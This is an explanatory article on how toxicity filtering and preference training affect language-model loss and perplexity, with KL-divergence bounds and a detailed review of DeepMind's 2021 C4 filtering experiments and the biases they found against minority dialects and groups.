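# Avoiding undesirable content and keeping language modelling quality: what filtering and preference training cost

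## What language models are trained to match, and how a loss of quality is measured

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for text. Developers train it on a very large body of documents, mostly from the web, and it learns to produce text that resembles them. Some of these documents contain undesirable content, such as insults, private data and knowledge useful for building weapons. Developers can remove such material from the training data (filtering) or train the model towards text that people rate as acceptable (preference training). Either method can also make the model worse at things nobody objects to. This side effect is hard to measure because language models are usually judged by how well they predict text, and a model that has become bad at predicting insults scores worse on that measure even if nothing else has changed.

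### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software splits the training documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give the token that came next a higher probability. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) expresses this objective as maximizing the sum of the log probabilities of all tokens in the training documents. Every token has the same weight in that sum, including those that make up a slur. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the same process as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits.

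Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. According to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly speaking, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

Raschka also gives a small example of how to score a prediction. Take the sentence "I really like chocolate", show the model the first three words, and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 0.25, the negative natural logarithm is 1.39. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Doing this for every token of a held-out text, meaning text that was not in the training data, and averaging gives the language modelling loss:

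loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.37 is a perplexity of about 10.7, and a loss of 2.66 is a perplexity of about 14.3. Loosely, the first model is as uncertain at each step as if it had to pick among eleven equally likely tokens, and the second as if it had to pick among fourteen.

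Those two losses come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which measured 2.37 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2.66 for the same design after a strict filter had removed training text with any noticeable chance of being toxic. The filter raised the loss by 0.29 nats, about as much as shrinking the model to less than a third of its size, since an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters had a loss of 2.62. Such comparisons are valid only if the models are tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way. When the tokens differ, researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens and report bits per byte.

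KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution over texts is from another. To calculate it, one draws texts from the first distribution, divides the probability the first distribution gives each text by the probability the second gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. A model's average loss on text from the training distribution equals the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. When loss on unfiltered held-out text rises, the divergence therefore rises by the same number of nats, and the model matches the data less closely.

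When texts are drawn from the data, the measure heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people write, whereas when they are drawn from the model, it penalises the model for writing things that are rare in the data. Banning some content causes a minimum loss of quality that can be calculated exactly, and this minimum also depends on where the texts are drawn from.

Researchers cannot compute how probable a sentence is under the true distribution of web text, so Korbak and colleagues used GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, as a stand-in. They drew 4,096 short texts from GPT-3 and averaged the log ratio between the probability GPT-3 assigned to each text and the probability their own small models assigned. They point out that this measure is biased towards models trained the way GPT-3 was, with no constraint on content, and that a constraint can move a model away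 from GPT-3 without making it less able.

### Preference scores and thresholds

People can't read billions of tokens, so developers need software to recognise undesirable content. The software gives each piece of text a preference score, a number that measures how acceptable it is. Some scores come from a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people, and others come from rules. Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier for offensive text, a mixture of pattern matching and name recognition for private data, and a style checker that counts violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python code. A third source, common in post-training, is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict which of several texts people would prefer.

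Welbl and colleagues scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. Its score is the probability that readers would find a text toxic. A document at 0.7 is therefore more likely to be judged toxic than one at 0.5, but the score doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is.

Developers set a threshold on the filter's score and remove whatever text falls on the wrong side of it. A stricter threshold catches more of the bad text (higher recall) but also removes more good text (lower precision). Some errors are unavoidable because a word's meaning depends on context. For example, "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security, and only the surrounding words show which.

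In C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used, about 0.6% of documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, removed 78% of all documents. Nearly all of these scored below 0.5, meaning the classifier rated them more likely harmless than toxic.

One reason to be that strict is that models can learn from very little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which learned some basic French from scraps of French inside them. A filter that lets through a few percent of the bad text may therefore leave much of the ability in place. Rathi and Radford set their default threshold where the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, was highest. Their token classifier reached 0.894 and their document classifier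 0.941, so even after careful engineering, some bad text was missed and some good text was flagged.

### Four places to intervene

Deleting data is the most direct option. Korbak and colleagues write this as the same training objective, except that documents with an average score below the threshold contribute zero. The model then trains on the remaining documents more than once to reach the same total number of tokens. Filtering can also delete units smaller than a document, down to single tokens.

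Labelling and reweighting keep all the training text. Conditional training labels each sentence with a good or bad marker, trains the model on both kinds, and prompts it with the good marker when it is used. Reweighting multiplies each sentence's contribution to the training objective by a factor that grows with its preference score. Both methods are meant to let the model learn from undesirable content, including what it looks like, without imitating it.

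Training after pretraining, as used for chat assistants, includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs with high preference scores. The general ability a model loses during this training is called the alignment tax. Rathi and Radford object to relying on this stage because the unwanted knowledge stays in the base model, where users can often recover it with a clever prompt or a little more training.

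Filtering outputs does not change the model's parameters, so the model loses nothing it has learned. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations, returned the first that a separate classifier rated as safe enough, and used the least toxic of the four if none passed. The developer still has to control access to the model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the filter.

In practice, developers combine these methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining corpus, trained a separate copy of the model for safety with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merged what that copy had learned with the abilities of a second copy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filters for dangerous knowledge, lists several other leading developers that have publicly said they filter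 pretraining data for harmful content.

### Which rise in loss is a cost

A filter against undesirable content, such as insults, ought to make the model bad at predicting that content. If loss on it does not rise, the filter has failed. Language modelling quality has declined if loss rises on ordinary text, meaning held-out text that does not belong to the undesirable content.

Average loss on mixed test text doesn't show whether a filter made the model worse at predicting undesirable content or worse at predicting everything. Suppose 5% of the test tokens are undesirable content and the average loss rises by 0.05 nats. The loss could have risen by a full nat on that 5% and nowhere else, which would mean the filter worked without harming the model on other text. The same average would result if the loss rose by 0.05 nats on every token, in which case the filter harmed the model and achieved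 almost nothing.

The test text therefore has to be split by toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues did this for their strictest filter, the loss had risen by 0.90 nats on the most toxic documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic. But if the test text has the same mix as the rest of C4, toxic documents are so rare that they account for only about 0.005 of the 0.29-nat rise in the average, and almost all of the rise came from text that was probably harmless.

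Rathi and Radford designed their experiment around the split between a forget set, the knowledge a filter is meant to remove, and a retain set, the knowledge it should leave intact. Their forget set was medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They measured loss on medical papers, on biology papers, and on papers from unrelated fields such as physics and philosophy. Biology is the field closest to medicine, so an imprecise filter will damage the model's knowledge of it first.

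Results reported separately for toxic and non-toxic text depend on the classifier that sorts the test documents. Welbl and colleagues used the same classifier that had filtered the training data. If it mistakes a harmless text for a toxic one, similar texts are removed from training, and the resulting loss of quality is counted under "toxic", where it looks intended. This is a good reason to test separately on text that classifiers are known to misjudge, such as text about minority groups.

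The real cost can have at least four causes:

- Less data. The filtered corpus is smaller, and the model has to repeat it or train for a shorter time. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which tested filters for text quality, found that larger models with enough training did better on the unfiltered pool.
- Wrongly removed text. The classifier's false alarms take whole subjects or dialects with them.
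- Lost variety. What remains can be narrower than ordinary text, even if every removed document deserved removal. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that this makes models less robust.
- A changed training objective. Reweighting deletes nothing, but the model no longer aims purely at predicting the data, and its predictions can suffer for that reason alone.

Filtering experiments usually mix the first three. Deleting the same amount of text at random would be a simple control, because it separates the effect of having less data from the effect of which data was removed.

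### Why researchers also run benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. For models that share their training data, benchmarks are nearly redundant next to loss, which is easier to measure and changes more smoothly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that such models have the same capabilities whenever they have the same perplexity, even if they differ in size or architecture.

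Filtering breaks that condition. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared how loss on one body of text relates to loss on another and to test performance, and found that changing the pretraining data shifted the relation most. Two models with equal loss, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, may therefore differ in what they can do. However, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models from several methods of stretching a limited corpus all fell on one curve from loss to capability. Stretching a corpus is a milder change than cutting a subject out of it, though, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) ran benchmarks as a check even without such a cut. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss describes the base model and does not depend on later reinforcement learning. How well it tracks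 ability in general is disputed.

Two measures of quality gave very different results in Korbak and colleagues' experiment with Python code. Filtering out untidy code did more harm than any other method they tried, as measured by KL divergence from a larger code model. But it was the only method that kept up with ordinary pretraining at producing working programs when allowed a hundred attempts per problem. The larger model writes plenty of untidy code, so a model that avoids it will have a high KL divergence from the larger model whether or not its own code runs.

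Benchmarks are of little use for small models, which fail them. Rathi and Radford got no usable signal from benchmarks on their smaller models, so they ran them only on the largest, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and relied on loss for the rest. This is why so much of the evidence on filtering is reported as loss, measured in nats.

Researchers usually plot the undesirable behaviour on one axis and the loss of quality on the other, with each trained model as a point. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Rathi and Radford varied their filter's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model at each setting. This gave one curve for deleting documents and another for deleting tokens. At equal loss on medicine, deleting tokens gave lower loss on biology across the whole curve,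 so it was the better method on these two measures.

Most comparisons are less clear-cut. A frontier includes only the options someone has tried, and it doesn't show how much quality is worth giving up for a given reduction in bad text. It can also change with the measure of quality. When quality was measured by KL divergence, conditional training was on the frontier in all three of Korbak and colleagues' tasks, but when it was measured by performance on the programming problems, filtering and two kinds of reweighting equalled or beat conditional training.

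## How much a ban on content must cost in theory

Deleting undesirable content changes the distribution that a model learns to match. If the classifier never errs and the model can learn any distribution perfectly, one can calculate exactly how far that distribution has to move. This distance is a lower limit on how much a ban reduces language modelling quality, and it is very small.

### The closest distribution without the banned text

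Let p be the distribution of the training text, so that p(x) is the probability of drawing document x from it, and let u be the share of documents that are undesirable. A model that obeys the ban gives probability zero to all of these. Many distributions do that, including one that repeats a single harmless sentence forever. The one closest to p comes from deleting the undesirable documents and scaling up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1 again:

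p_ok(x) = p(x) / (1 − u) if x is acceptable, and 0 if it is not.

To check that nothing is closer, take any distribution q that obeys the ban, and write KL(q ‖ p) for the divergence when the texts come from q. On acceptable text p(x) equals (1 − u) × p_ok(x), so

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] = KL(q ‖ p_ok) − ln(1 − u).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The smallest possible value is therefore −ln(1 − u), and only p_ok reaches it. The general result comes from the information theorist Imre Csiszár, and *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied it to language models.

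With u = 0.01, the minimum is about 0.01 nats per document, or 0.00002 nats per token for a document of 500 tokens. The strictest filter in the DeepMind study removed 78% of all documents, and even then the minimum is only 1.51 nats per document.

The other term in the equation, KL(q ‖ p_ok), measures how much further the model moves from the original distribution than the ban requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five possible texts, three of which are acceptable and have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. These sum to 0.5, so the closest distribution that obeys the ban doubles them to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its divergence from the original is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that produces only the first text also obeys the ban, but its divergence is 2.30 nats.

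The ideal model p_ok predicts acceptable text slightly better than p does. Because it gives insults no probability, it gives each acceptable document 1/(1 − u) times the probability that p does. With u = 0.01, this lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per acceptable document, which is the value of KL(p_ok ‖ p). KL(p ‖ p_ok), which averages over the unfiltered data, is infinite however small u is, because p_ok has infinite loss on undesirable documents. Neither value means that a perfect ban makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

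### Why real filters cost more

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes two ways that changing a model's behaviour can go wrong. The developer can choose a target distribution that does not capture what people want, or the model can fail to get close to the target. For a filter, the first happens when the classifier makes mistakes and the second when the model has trouble learning.

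Suppose the classifier also deletes acceptable documents that make up a share f of the total. The ideal model's divergence from p is then −ln(1 − u − f), which depends only on the total share deleted, not on whether the documents were undesirable. This divergence is still small, but the model gives zero probability to some ordinary text, so its loss on that text is infinite. In C4, deleting only the documents rated more likely toxic than not would give a minimum divergence of 0.006 nats per document, so nearly all of the strictest filter's 1.51 nats come from deleting text rated probably harmless.

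Even perfect learning would not fix that, and in practice models don't learn perfectly. Khalifa and colleagues tested how well a small version of GPT-2 could learn to include the word "amazing" in every text. They drew a million texts from the model, which took about 48 hours, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained the word. They set 500 of these aside for validation and fine-tuned the model on the rest. At the point of lowest validation loss, only 56% of the model's new texts contained the word, even though every training text did. Further training raised the percentage, but by then the model was memorising its examples and validation loss was rising. This requirement is far stricter than a ban on 1% of text, because it excludes nearly everything the model would normally write, and 4,100 examples are very few by the standards of pretraining.

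They also mention the extreme case of banning every sentence whose hash is odd. A hash function turns a text into what looks like a random number, so this ban removes half of all sentences. The minimum cost is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats per sentence, but a network almost certainly couldn't learn which half to avoid. The minimum depends only on how much text the ban removes, but the difficulty of learning the ban depends on where the boundary between allowed and banned text runs. Toxicity depends on context and tone, so its boundary is harder to learn than that of a single banned word.

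The infinite losses do not occur in practice, because a language model gives every possible next token some positive probability. It can make undesirable text very unlikely but not impossible.

### Penalising bad text instead of banning it

Preference training usually works with a softer target. Each text gets a reward r(x), which is a preference score, and the developer looks for the distribution q that maximises

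average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The number β sets the price of moving away from p. A large β keeps the model close to the original, while a small β lets it chase reward. The best q has an exact formula:

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(x) = β ln [p_β(x)/p(x)] + β ln Z. Put this in place of the reward and the whole objective becomes

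β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_β).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q equals p_β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then p_β is the distribution of text given that it is inoffensive.

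Suppose 5% of text is bad (u = 0.05) and β = 0.5. The reward is −1 for bad text and 0 for everything else. Each bad text then keeps exp(−2), or 13.5%, of its former weight. Z is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.957, so the share of bad text falls to 0.0068/0.957, about 0.7%. The divergence from p is 0.030 nats per document, compared with 0.051 for a full ban. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β, with all changes in nats per document.

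| β | Share of bad text | KL(p_β ‖ p) | Change in loss on acceptable text | Change in loss on bad text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty on bad text | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.013 | −0.032 | +0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.030 | −0.044 | +1.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.046 | −0.050 | +3.95 |
| full ban | 0 | 0.051 | −0.051 | infinite |

The first reductions in bad text require the least divergence for the amount removed. At β = 0.5, 86% of the bad text is gone, with 59% of the divergence that a full ban requires. The choice of β determines how much bad text remains, but β is hard to interpret, so Dymetman recommends stating the target share directly.

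The loss on acceptable text again does not rise, but only because this reward has two values. Many reward models also score some acceptable texts higher than others. Suppose half of all acceptable text is plain and half is polite, and the reward is 0 for plain text and 1 for polite text. With β = 0.5, the share of plain text drops from 50% to 12%, and the loss on it rises by 1.43 nats per document. The loss on polite text falls by 0.57, so the average over both rises by 0.43. A graded reward raises the average loss on acceptable text even for a model that learns its target perfectly, because the reward moves the target away from how people write.

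As β approaches zero, p_β turns into p_ok, the hard ban. But if β is exactly zero, only the average reward counts, and every distribution without bad text scores the same, including one that repeats a single harmless sentence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that this collapse does not come from a badly designed reward. Even if one text really were the best, nobody would want a model that writes only that text.

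A very small β can also cause problems, because real models can only approximate p_β. In Dymetman's toy case, one imperfect model produces bad text 7% of the time but otherwise keeps the right proportions. Another produces bad text only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one text. When β is below about 0.064, the second model scores better on the objective. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-2 towards "very positive" text with a KL penalty. Out of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

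Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples texts from the model being trained, so it barely penalizes the model for leaving out good text. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this is why such training reduces variety. They took the filtered distribution as an explicit target and trained models to match it, using a family of measures that ranges from this direction of KL divergence to the opposite one. On theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, models trained with measures close to the opposite direction solved more problems when allowed 256 attempts, but fewer on the first attempt.

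Ordinary pretraining on filtered data already works in that opposite direction, since the texts come from p_ok. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to cover all the remaining acceptable text, and less strongly to reduce the probability of banned text to zero.

### What average loss can hide when outputs are filtered

Filtering a model's outputs can produce these same distributions without any training. The software draws a text from the model and accepts it if the classifier labels it acceptable. If not, the software accepts the text with a small probability a, and otherwise draws again. Welbl and colleagues include that small probability so that the loop cannot run forever. Setting a = 0.135 gives the same distribution as the β = 0.5 example above.

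Since no text has an acceptance probability below a, one can limit the damage to the loss. Write c(x) for the probability of accepting text x. The filtered system produces x with probability p(x) c(x) / Z, where p is now the unfiltered model's distribution and Z is the average acceptance probability. Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least a, so the filtered probability is at least a × p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives the bound:

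rise in loss per token ≤ −(ln a) / n.

With a = 0.01, the loss can rise by at most 0.046 nats per token for documents of 100 tokens and 0.0046 for documents of 1,000 tokens. Lowering a from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million makes the filter so strict that it almost never lets a flagged text through, but only doubles the limit.

The bound holds for any classifier, however bad, and Welbl and colleagues present it as a warning. Their example is a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. Suppose such texts make up 1% of what the model writes, each is 100 tokens long, and a is 0.01. After filtering, they make up about 0.01%, so the topic has almost disappeared. Yet the loss on these texts has risen by only 0.046 nats per token, and the average loss over all texts by less than 0.0004, compared with 0.29 for the strictest DeepMind training filter.

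The loss changes so little because the filter penalises a document only once, whatever its length. Most of that penalty falls on the first few words, where the text introduces the banned topic. Once a sentence is clearly about an actress, the filter penalises every continuation equally, so the penalty cancels out and the system predicts the remaining words as well as before. It keeps all its knowledge of the topic but almost never introduces it.

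Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) make an older version of the argument about image models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They consider a system that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. Its loss per image exceeds the excellent model's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is small given that the losses of real models on 32-by-32 images can differ by thousands of nats. Low loss is therefore a poor guide to what a system will produce on its own. Conversely, a program that just replays stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a terrible loss on new ones. Low loss is still useful for other tasks, as the paper shows that the noisy mixture would classify images or fill in missing pixels about as well as the excellent model alone.

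Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the rise in loss for a filter that picks the best of four outputs. The limits were all between 0.09 and 0.13 nats per token on sentences about male and female actors and about four ethnic groups. A large gap between groups indicates bias, but small, similar limits are only weak evidence that the filter treats the groups alike, because a heavily biased filter can also produce small limits.

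They extend the warning to filters on training data. If a model matched its data perfectly, training a second model on its filtered outputs would be the same as training on the filtered original data, so the second model would have both the small rise in loss and the missing topic. The guarantee does not apply to a filter that deletes every flagged document, because a is then zero and the bound is infinite. A real model trained without a topic also never learns the topic's names and facts, so its loss should rise throughout a document on that topic and be easier to notice. Suppression is hardest to detect from loss when the model has kept its knowledge of the topic, or has learned it from the few documents the filter missed. Counting how often the topic comes up in the model's samples would reveal the suppression directly.

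## DeepMind's toxicity filters on web text, 2021

In theory, removing a small share of bad text should barely affect a language model's quality. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered copies of the same web corpus. Mild filters did little harm. The strictest filter made the model clearly worse at predicting harmless text, and filtering reduced performance more on text by and about some groups of people than others.

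### How the experiment worked

C4 holds about 365 million English web documents. Welbl and colleagues scored them for toxicity with Perspective API and trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models. One used every document, and the others used only documents scoring at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. All four trained for 300,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, so the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one.

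These thresholds are unusually low. Welbl and colleagues consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating online comments, and they acknowledge that their own filters remove documents the classifier was unsure about. The filters may be even stricter than they appear. Welbl and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer on the web. If 1% of web documents are toxic, a document scoring 0.2 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.05 about 1 in 1,900. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If the DeepMind team submitted whole documents, the filters kept or removed each page based only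 on its first few sentences.

The "unfiltered" corpus was C4, whose creators had already deleted every document containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this step reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The drawbacks described below are therefore those of adding a second filter.

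To measure toxicity, Welbl and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings from the web, some of them toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening. The score is the share of openings with at least one continuation that Perspective rated above 0.5. This measure is harsh, because a model that wrote something toxic only 2% of the time would still produce at least one toxic continuation for about 40% of openings.

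### The last step was the expensive one

In the table, the least toxic test documents score below 0.1, and the most toxic score 0.5 or more. LAMBADA tests whether the model can guess the last word of a passage from a novel, which usually requires following the whole passage. The last column gives the chance of toxic output after a toxic opening.

| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Loss on all of C4 | Loss on least toxic | Loss on most toxic | LAMBADA accuracy | Chance of toxic output |
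|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.42 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.66 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% | 0.41 |

The filter at 0.2 lowered the chance of toxic output by 0.24 and raised the loss on the least toxic text by 0.03 nats. Tightening it to 0.1 lowered the chance by another 0.07 and left that loss almost unchanged. Tightening it to 0.05 lowered the chance by a further 0.15 but added 0.15 nats to the loss, nearly all of the total 0.17-nat increase. Loss on Wikipedia articles also rose most at the last step, going from 2.87 to 2.93, 2.97 and then 3.14.

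On the most toxic text, 60% of the total rise in loss came with the mildest filter, which makes sense because even that filter removed all such documents from the training data.

LAMBADA accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the lightest filter, 4.6 with the middle one and 9.0 with the strictest. The middle filter clearly lowered accuracy on this test, although the loss on the least toxic text doesn't show any harm. One possible reason is that novels contain quarrels, swearing and violence, so a toxicity filter may remove a lot of fiction, though Welbl and colleagues did not test this. The strictest filter's model did worse than an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, which got 41.9%, but it predicted the least toxic documents better, with a loss of 2.47 against 2.55. Filtering had therefore weakened it on particular kinds of text, rather than on all text as a smaller size does.

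### Less text or different text

Each filter changed both the amount and the kind of text the model learned from. Welbl and colleagues did not train a control model on a random 22% of C4, but their results still partly separate the effects of these two changes.

The strictest filter left 78 million documents, and training used 76.8 million sequences (300,000 steps of 256 sequences each). C4 documents average about 430 tokens, so training would have made slightly more than one pass over the smallest corpus if sequences were 512 tokens long, and nearly five if they were 2,048. Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting, meaning that the models did not seem to be memorising their training text at the expense of performance on new text. A shortage of text was therefore probably not the main problem, although it could have contributed if the sequences were the longer length.

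The losses suggest that the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount. The filter at 0.1 removed 43% of all documents, yet the loss on the least toxic test documents hardly changed. Those test documents all score below 0.1, so the filter left every training document of that kind in place. The strictest filter, at 0.05, removed about three fifths of them, since 57% of C4 documents score 0.1 or less and only 22% score 0.05 or less, and the loss jumped. But moving from the 0.1 filter to the 0.05 filter also shrank the corpus from 209 million to 78 million documents, so the experiment does not show how much of the jump came from either cause.

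### Filtering the outputs instead

Welbl and colleagues also applied their output filter, which allows up to four attempts, to the unfiltered model. They had trained its classifier on public comments that people had rated for toxicity, so that Perspective would not be used both to filter the output and to evaluate it. The chance of toxic output after a toxic opening fell from 0.87 to 0.31, which is lower than the 0.41 of the strictest training filter. After a harmless opening it was 0.05, against 0.17. The filter can require generating up to four times as much text, and the rise in loss stays within the limit derived earlier.

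This ranking depends on the length of the text. Twenty tokens are often too few to judge whether a text is toxic, and cutting it off mid-word can leave an accidental swear word at the end. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the strictest training filter scored 0.24 after toxic openings and the output filter scored 0.29. The output filter still did better after harmless openings, with 0.02 against 0.04.

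Combining the two methods seems better than using the strictest training filter alone. The mildest training filter with the output filter scored 0.16 on the short texts and 0.10 on the long ones, less than half the strictest training filter's scores. The underlying model's loss on the least toxic text was 0.03 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.17 for the strictest filter. Only a developer who controls access to the model can use this combination.

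### What human raters noticed

Forty-nine people rated samples of the models' output, with at least three ratings per text. They confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic and noticed almost no loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, grammar scored 0.98 for all four models. Comprehensibility fell from 0.98 with no filter to 0.97 with the strictest one, and consistency with the style and topic of the opening fell from 0.92 to 0.90.

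These ratings can rule out gibberish but little else, because the unfiltered model was already close to the top of the scale and the texts were at most 100 tokens long. A reader of one fluent paragraph can't tell which subjects or facts the model never learned. The strictly filtered model was worse at recognising toxicity. A simple classifier that used the model's internal representations to spot toxic comments got an F1 score of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the strictly filtered one.

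The raters' judgements differed most from Perspective's scores on the outputs with the highest scores. They judged most of the strongly detoxified models' texts scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. One text with a score of 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale. Among outputs scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% with the strictest filter. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

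Some of this increase would happen even if the classifier treated every group equally, because its mistakes make up a larger share of what it flags once real insults become rare. For the same reason, the 0.41 in the table probably overstates how toxic the strictly filtered model still was, though the automatic scores cannot show by how much.

### Which groups lost most

Welbl and colleagues compared the models on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four ethnic groups in the United States. The unfiltered model predicted text about men and women equally well, with a loss of 3.41 on both. Every filter raised the loss more on text about women than about men. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, followed by text about Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic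 Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), so the filters did not simply widen an existing gap.

The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), the variety associated with white Americans. Filtering increased the loss more for African-American English. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter that uses these scores will remove a larger share of text in African-American English.

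The same bias affects the measurement of toxicity. When the strictly filtered model continued African-American English tweets, Perspective found toxic output for 22% of them, compared with 14% of the other tweets. Human raters saw no such difference. Their average scores were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

A few months earlier, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had found a similar pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They left the pretraining data unchanged and applied four detoxification methods, all based on the same collection of labelled comments, to a trained GPT-2 model. One of these methods, PPLM, uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 (a rise of 0.74 nats per token) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 (1.46 nats per token)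 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

To compare dialects, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African-American English and another variety of English, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. They then used GeDi, which steers the model with a second, smaller one, and increased its strength step by step. The ratio between the two perplexities rose to almost 400, by which point the model was useless for the dialect, though milder settings did much less harm. Perplexity rose on all the tweets, probably in part because the labelled data consisted of website comments, not tweets.

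Unlike the DeepMind team, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed a loss of quality. Their raters compared continuations from the original model and a detoxified model side by side. They usually preferred the original for staying on topic. They also usually preferred it for fluency, except when the detoxified model had been further trained on harmless comments. The detoxified models did even worse when the opening was in African-American English. A side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that separate ratings miss when nearly every text gets full marks. The DeepMind team also measured quality on general web text, where worse performance on one dialect would hardly show, and removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the raters saw them.

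### Where the bias comes from

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Raters who don't know African-American English tend to mistake it for rudeness. And because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier can learn to treat a minority group's name as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. They add that Jigsaw never documented who rated Perspective's training data, so outsiders who measure its biases can't trace them to a cause.

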